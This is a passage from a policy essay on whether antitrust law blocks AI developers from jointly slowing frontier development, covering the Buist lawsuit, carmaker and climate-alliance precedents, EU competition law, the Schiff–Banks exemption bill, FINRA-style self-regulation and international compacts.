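Altman's remark can also be read innocently. He was talking about work to give others confidence in OpenAI's safety, including embedded evaluators, and a company can let evaluators in without anyone's permission. Treating questions about the law as evidence of guilt would give companies a reason not to ask them.

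The plaintiffs would also have trouble proving a loss. They need to show that they paid for models worse than competition would have produced, but Anthropic and OpenAI both released record-setting models in November. To win damages, they would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so that part of the case may be stronger.

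By early December, the press had reported no ruling. The companies will presumably ask the judge to dismiss the case under *Twombly*. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about the talks, which might matter more than anything the executives wrote in public. Each further joint step on pacing during the case would also give the plaintiffs new evidence.

### Carmakers that agreed not to compete on clean exhaust

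In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of jointly holding back equipment that reduces smog. It alleged that since 1953 the carmakers had shared patents on this equipment without charge and agreed to install new devices only on dates they all accepted. Sharing patents meant that no carmaker could gain much by inventing a better device first. The companies settled the same year without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the arrangement was illegal.

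The European Commission went further in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014, they and Daimler had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of its tanks and on how much of it cars would use, and so reassured one another that nobody would clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel that concerned only technical development and involved no price fixing or division of markets.

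AI developers could reply that the carmakers agreed to do less for public safety, whereas a pause would do more. That moral difference is important, but the agreements are uncomfortably similar in law because both limit how quickly a product improves. A pact could also slow safety work by accident. If developers agreed to a common 14-day wait, a developer that would have chosen 90 days might wait only 14. A rule that sets a minimum level of caution is therefore easier to defend than one that sets the same level for everyone.

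The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable. They could standardize the opening drivers use to refill the tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software for dosing it. AI developers could similarly build a shared tool for testing models or agree on the format of an approval request, but they could not agree on how good the models may become.

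An agreement to exceed the legal minimum can also prompt an antitrust investigation. In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government was planning. The Justice Department, under a president who opposed California's limits, opened an antitrust investigation within weeks. It closed the case about six months later without taking action, probably because each company had made its agreement with a state government rather than only with its rivals.

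### Climate alliances that shrank without a ruling

Companies may leave a restraint agreement long before a judge considers it. The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, founded in 2021, asked insurers to move the businesses they cover towards net-zero emissions by 2050. Munich Re left in March 2023, saying it couldn't pursue these goals collectively without material antitrust risk. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members and questioned whether the alliance was legal. More than half of its roughly 30 members had left by mid-year, and it closed in 2024.

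Other climate groups followed. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance around the start of 2025, and it ceased operations that October. Texas and ten other states sued the investment managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that the firms had used their shares in coal companies to reduce the supply of coal. The firms denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue.

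Antitrust law does not explain all of these departures. Donald Trump had won the presidency by the time the banks left, and climate promises had become a political liability. A company that wanted to leave anyway could cite legal risk without saying it had changed its mind about the climate. Still, the insurers' departures suggest that a letter from state officials can be enough to break up an alliance whose members gain little from staying.

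AI developers might hold out longer, because many of them think an accident would hurt them directly. But Texas or Florida could sue four companies much more easily than an industry of thousands.

### European law and the professions

A pact among American developers would also have to comply with European law if it affected customers there. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Few AI pacts would fall outside that description. The prohibition also covers decisions by industry associations and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching a definite agreement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that a single meeting can be enough to establish a concerted practice.

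Public announcements can also count. In 2016, fourteen container-shipping companies promised to change how they announced planned price increases after the Commission suspected the announcements helped them coordinate. The September exchange about pacing was also public, though it concerned safety and set no figures.

In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined 14 proposed forms of cooperation among AI companies under European law. They noted that fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or $5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, and that private claims can cost far more. Even so, they concluded that such cooperation should not raise serious concerns if it is carefully structured. Their article appeared shortly before the Commission fined the carmakers, which is a reason to be less confident that their conclusion holds for agreements that limit technical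 progress.

European law offers an exemption that American law lacks in this form. Under Article 101(3), companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A joint safety test could meet these conditions fairly easily. A pause would be harder to defend, because developers would have to show that slowing their work led to better products or to progress. They might succeed if they could prove that the extra time produced safer models and that no company would have paused alone.

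Professional rules are easier to defend under antitrust law. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice considered a Dutch bar rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The rule limited competition, since some clients wanted both services from one firm. But the Court held that it didn't violate the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and their clients' secrets. A rule that a lawyer must check an AI system's work before filing it in court seems at least as easy to justify.

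AI developers would have difficulty defending a pause under *Wouters*. The Dutch bar regulated a profession under powers the state had given it, and no legislature has given developers similar powers. In a 2023 case about a proposed football Super League, the Court of Justice also held that the *Wouters* reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. The Commission put the carmakers' agreement in that category, and it might do the same with an agreement whose stated purpose is to slow everyone down.

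### Is antitrust law a barrier or an excuse?

There is good evidence that antitrust law discourages cooperation. Because of it, members of the Frontier Model Forum avoided discussing how to counter Chinese copying of their models, though such a discussion would be far less restrictive than a pause. The *Buist* plaintiffs needed only six days and a collection of public statements to sue. The prospect of such a case can deter a company even if it doesn't expect to lose.

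Others think the companies exaggerate the problem. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration has dismissed it as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also thought ordinary antitrust principles could deal with genuine safety cooperation, though many wanted clearer guidance from the authorities. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition.

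Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different conduct. Antitrust law is a poor excuse for a company that fails to share safety research, admit evaluators or publish its own limits. It also doesn't explain why a developer won't slow down alone. The reason companies give is that a rival would overtake them, which would be true even without antitrust law.

Antitrust law is a barrier to the assurances that might make a joint slowdown possible. In the stag hunt, each firm will hold back if it is confident that the others will too, and the surest way to give it that confidence is a binding promise with inspections and penalties. A company can also try to build confidence by holding back first and hoping that rivals copy it. But it bears the whole disadvantage until a rival responds, and its lawyers will tell it not to ask rivals about their plans.

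## Could an exemption or a government-backed body make joint restraint lawful and durable?

An antitrust exemption could make a joint slowdown lawful and stop customers from suing over it, but it would do little to make the slowdown last, because members could still cheat. An industry regulator under government supervision, or a law that sets the same limit for every developer, could make a slowdown both lawful and durable. Congress had created neither by early December 2026, and two influential Republican senators had ruled out an exemption.

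In the two-firm example, a complete exemption would remove a 10% risk of triple damages, lowering the minimum discount factor from about 0.68 back to 0.57. But slow detection, the hope of a lasting lead and competition from outsiders would weaken the pact as much as before. To keep a firm from racing alone, someone has to be able to take away the $400 million a quarter it would gain by doing so.

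| Remedy | Does it protect a joint slowdown from antitrust suits? | Does it punish a firm that breaks away? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from the Justice Department or opinion from the FTC | Only from that agency | No |
| Registering a joint research project | No | No |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Yes, if the government sponsors it | No |
| Joint lobbying for a law | No, only the lobbying | No |
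| The Schiff–Banks exemption bill | Yes, if the companies can prove their purpose | Only through the companies' own contract |
| Supervised industry regulator | Yes, for rules the government has approved | Yes |
| State laws on published safety frameworks | The companies don't need an agreement | Slightly |
| National limit on every developer | The companies don't need an agreement | Yes, if the fines are large enough |

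### What can companies ask for today?

Before signing an agreement, a company can submit its plan and the relevant documents to the Justice Department, which replies with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to sue. The department can change its mind later, and the letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. It can withdraw one, but it won't pursue a company that relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stops the conduct once the opinion is withdrawn.

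Both procedures often take months, which an article in Just Security calls too slow for urgent problems. The agencies can move faster, and in March 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic cooperation within seven days of receiving the necessary information. But a quick answer helps only if it is favorable, which the Trump administration's talk of "moat-digging" makes unlikely.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection to joint research. Judges must assess such projects under the rule of reason. If companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, so customers who lost $2 billion would receive $2 billion instead of $6 billion. Since 2004 the Act has also limited damages against organizations that write standards through open and balanced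 procedures, but not against the companies that take part.

This would suit a jointly built safety test but wouldn't cover a slowdown. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act excludes both agreements that restrict output and most promises to limit research outside the joint project. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the Act to allow temporary limits on output that respond to a specific danger and are subject to review.

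The Defense Production Act could protect a joint slowdown from antitrust claims without new legislation. The president, or an official acting for him, must determine that there is a threat to national defence and invite companies to make a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must also conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Companies that follow the agreement then have a defence against both federal and state claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate medical supplies. The agreement took effect in August, nearly five months after the president authorized the effort.

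AI developers can't start this procedure without the government, and they could leave the agreement at any time. The government can also use the Act against restraint, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic in February.

Competitors may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about railways that had campaigned against truckers, that joint appeals to the government don't violate antitrust law, even when the aim is to hurt competitors. AI developers can therefore start lobbying together now, without permission. But the protection covers only the campaign, so developers who jointly ask Congress for a compulsory 90-day wait can't privately agree to observe it before it becomes law.

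### The missing guidelines

In 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department published general guidelines for companies working with competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

The old guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally object. One covered groups with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and another covered joint research if at least three independent competitors were doing similar work. A pact among the leading AI developers would probably have fallen outside both, so restoring the guidelines wouldn't make a joint slowdown legally safe. It would mainly reassure smaller groups and companies that want to share research.

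The agencies have since asked the public what should replace the guidelines. The research institute RAND and several other organizations urged them to address AI. According to Just Security, the agencies had still issued nothing on AI security when the exemption bill appeared in July.

Even good guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. In April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained nervous. Congress passed an exemption for such sharing in December 2015, 20 months later, and a delay of that length would be very long in AI.

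### The exemption bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to create an exemption for AI security, modelled partly on the one for cyber threats. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. Banks's office, in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the exemption would cover much more than espionage.

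The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI. The risks include AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to this. An agreement to slow AI development would therefore qualify. An agreement to relieve overworked bank clerks probably wouldn't, because the bill covers threats to human control from AI systems, not from understaffing at a bank.

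Suppose three developers agreed to wait 90 days before using any new model for research on its successor. They would first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the limit. They could then begin without waiting for approval, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. If subscribers sued, the developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement served another purpose.

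The exemption would give AI developers the safety defence that the Supreme Court refused to the engineers in 1978, but they might have difficulty proving that safety was their purpose. A slowdown also saves money on training, and plaintiffs would search the companies' messages for mentions of those savings. Companies that failed to prove their purpose would still face triple damages. The exemption would therefore improve their chances in court but wouldn't prevent lawsuits.

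The government could also stop a pact made in good faith if it showed that the pact was likely to increase the risks overall, including the risk of dangerous AI development by China. An administration that believed a slowdown would help China could use this clause to end the pact if it persuaded a judge.

The bill contains no penalty for a company that breaks the agreement, but it could indirectly make penalties possible. American courts generally won't enforce a contract that violates antitrust law, so a company can't sue a rival for breaking an illegal pact. If the bill made the pact lawful, the companies could presumably include a fine of more than $400 million a quarter and ask a court to enforce it. They would still have to agree to the fine, and the bill wouldn't affect a developer that stayed out.

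Congress had come close to a similar exemption before. In June, Latta proposed an earlier version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It would have removed the companies' protection if the attorney general or the FTC merely determined that they were acting in bad faith. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in that bill at one stage, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

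No exemption had become law by early December. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists no action on the House version after it was introduced and referred to the Judiciary Committee on the same day.

### Why the companies' request met resistance

The bill had attracted little public attention before 12 September, when Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver and Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Three days later, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world in which I will consent" to giving three or four of history's most powerful companies an exemption so that they could collude. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused the companies of trying to lock in a monopoly and said that if they were about to destroy the world, they should simply stop. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust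 exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reproduces both senators' remarks from Politico.

Cruz's advice does not address each company's fear of being the only one to stop. But his suspicion is understandable, because a waiver would also make it easier for the companies to coordinate on matters unrelated to safety.

Hawley prefers to make companies pay for damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he is preparing a bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have pressed for a vote on their AI legislation. As the two-firm example showed, liability can lead companies to restrain themselves without an agreement, though less reliably when a catastrophe would cost more than the company owns.

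Most of the antitrust specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred agency guidance to an exemption. One feared that technology would soon make an exemption obsolete, and noted that agencies can amend guidance more easily. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber concluded that almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special rule for AI.

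Guidance works for safety tests and shared research, but it can't make a slowdown lawful if existing law forbids one.

Although Hanley and Rao call the companies' request a ruse, they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they call "real leadership". *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that the motive is financial. Anthropic and OpenAI spend enormous sums on new models, and a joint slowdown could let them cut costs that neither dares to cut alone.

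That motive is plausible, but a company that welcomes the savings from a slowdown can also sincerely believe that it would reduce the risk of accidents. The public should judge an exemption by what it allows the companies to do, since nobody can measure their sincerity. An exemption that required outside auditors, a public notice and an end date would be much harder to abuse than one with a secret notice like that in the Schiff–Banks bill.

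### Would safety rules shut out smaller firms?

Large companies can use safety rules against competitors, as steel companies did when they packed a meeting to keep plastic pipe out of a building code. But an exemption affects small firms differently than regulation does, and critics of the AI companies often treat the two as the same threat.

If only the leaders agree to slow down, smaller developers get time to catch up, so a voluntary slowdown is a poor way to protect a monopoly. The danger to competition comes from rules that everyone must follow, particularly if the leaders help to write them. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that the chair, Ferguson, called for deep suspicion of companies that seek an exemption while also lobbying for regulation, though he said this was his personal opinion.

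Fixed costs are the simplest way for a rule to hurt a small competitor. Suppose audits, evaluators and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small firms. California's law on safety frameworks applies in full only to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

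Such a threshold may let a small company with a dangerous model escape the rules. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that company, but someone would have to test the model first.

Uncertainty about antitrust law also favours large companies, because they can afford more lawyers. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect developers of any size, and Just Security argues that start-ups need this more than the members of the Frontier Model Forum do. However, the bill explicitly excludes boycotts and market-sharing only from its protection for sharing information, not from its protection for agreements to delay AI. Companies would still have to prove that a delay agreement served only safety, and Congress could easily add the missing exclusion.

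### How brokers police themselves

Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it withdrew its guidelines, has called self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). American securities brokers also regulate themselves, but with much more government involvement. Congress authorized this arrangement in 1938, and its main body today is FINRA, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly want to copy.

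Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so a broker can't escape its rules by giving up membership. FINRA inspects its members, fines them and can bar people from the industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and reviews its punishments. A similar arrangement for AI companies would also solve much of their antitrust problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that customers couldn't use antitrust law to challenge rules that Congress had placed under the SEC's active supervision.

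*Gordon* also shows the danger of an exemption. The rules in that case set minimum brokers' commissions, which would normally be price fixing. The exchange's members had fixed commissions since 1792, and they continued for four decades after the SEC began to supervise them, until the SEC ended the practice in 1975.

Supervision failed again in the 1990s, on the Nasdaq stock market. Economists noticed in 1994 that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade artificially high. The SEC found in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor had not policed the dealers adequately and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors. An AI regulator dominated by three developers could fail in the same way.

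The planned AI body would reportedly lack both FINRA's government oversight and its power to punish. Its rules would also have no special protection from antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied such protection even to North Carolina's dental board, a state agency, because practising dentists controlled it and the state didn't actively supervise it. The board had ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth.

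Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors inside banks have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. FINRA's history supports him, but it also suggests that an industry body can handle much of the daily supervision once those penalties exist. The government would need enough of its own experts to notice when that body was protecting its members. It would also have to review the body's harshest penalties quickly. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

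### Making companies follow their own rules

California's lighter method holds each large developer to its own published safety framework and needs no agreement among competitors. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

The penalties are much too small to stop a company from racing. In the two-firm example, a firm that races alone gains $400 million in a quarter, while California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Even if a court counted every day of the quarter as a separate violation, the fines would total about $90 million. The law probably deters companies more by making a breach public than by fining them.

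A developer can also avoid the fine by changing its framework. California requires it to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change, so rivals may learn of a weaker rule only after it has taken effect. If the law required 90 days' notice before a company could weaken a rule, rivals would have time to respond and the company could not gain by surprise. This small amendment would do more to stabilize a pact than a somewhat larger fine would.

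Congress might suspend these state laws before anyone finds out how well they work. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would set federal rules for the most powerful models but would not directly cover most businesses that use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). It would therefore do little to keep human approval in place at banks or hospitals.

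### One limit for everyone

A statute that applied to every developer would make most of the antitrust debate unnecessary. A recent executive order asks developers to let the government review their most powerful models for 30 days before release. A company that chose to allow 90 days would lose 60 days to its rivals, and an agreement among them all to wait 90 days might be illegal. Just Security uses a similar case to argue for an exemption, but a law requiring 90 days would also solve the problem, and it would bind even a company that preferred 30.

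Fines would have to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. In the two-firm example, that meant more than $800 million a quarter if the authorities caught half of all breaches. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. That would deter a breach lasting a quarter, but deterring one lasting a year would take a fine of more than $3.2 billion. The Act doesn't limit the pace of development, but its fines are much closer than California's to what a pacing law would need.

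A government can also stop a company directly. In June, Amodei proposed letting the American government block the release of unsafe AI in narrow circumstances, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). The government delayed particular models over the summer, but it improvised with export controls and informal pressure. A statute could tell developers in advance which test results would block a release and let them appeal.

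David Sacks, the former Trump official, opposes such a regulator, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He warns that companies would wait a long time for approval of their models and that China wouldn't accept the same constraints. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Delays are a real risk if the regulator has too few experts, but Congress could set a deadline after which a company may release its model unless the regulator objects.

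A more serious difficulty is that laws change slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A limit on computing power could be out of date within a year if developers found a way to make the same progress with fewer chips. Congress could let an agency revise the limit, as the National Institutes of Health revised its rules on genetic research. That would keep the law current, but companies could then lobby the agency.

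### Foreign rivals and the British proposal

An American law wouldn't bind a laboratory in China. In the two-firm example, an outsider that took $300 million a quarter from each member made the pact pointless. A statute would require the two firms to keep holding back even then, so they would have reason to lobby Congress for repeal, since they could no longer just abandon the pact.

American companies seem to have room for a slowdown of half a year at most. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, but that copying had helped cut that lead to four to six months. The exemption bill might lengthen the lead a little by letting American companies act together against copying. For example, they could all restrict their newest models to trusted customers at first. If only one company did this, Chinese developers could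 copy a competitor's model instead.

The United States could also apply its limits to any model sold to Americans, wherever the developer is based. This would give foreign companies a commercial reason to comply, but it wouldn't work well against open-weight models that anyone can download.

Britain has proposed starting with an agreement between governments. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham urged countries to agree that people must always keep control. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call in November.

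The G20 can't fine anyone, and it usually acts by consensus, so either country could weaken the text. The compact would bind developers only once governments turned it into law. Britain may not legislate first, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If other governments also wait for the compact, they will repeat the companies' mistake of waiting for one another.

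Banking rules suggest that a non-binding agreement can work if a few large markets move first. In the 1980s, American and British regulators wanted banks to hold more capital against losses, but feared that their banks would lose business to Japanese competitors that held less. In January 1987 the two countries proposed a common standard, implying that foreign banks might have to meet it to operate in New York and London. Japan soon joined the negotiations, and the main banking countries agreed on the Basel Accord in 1988. The accord had no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

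Regulators have since delayed the Basel rules in the same way, by waiting for each other. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the latest set by a year, to 2027, to see what the United States would do. Governments could at least see who had fallen behind, since a bank's capital appears in its audited accounts. A compact on AI would need a comparable figure for human control, and nobody has yet agreed on one.
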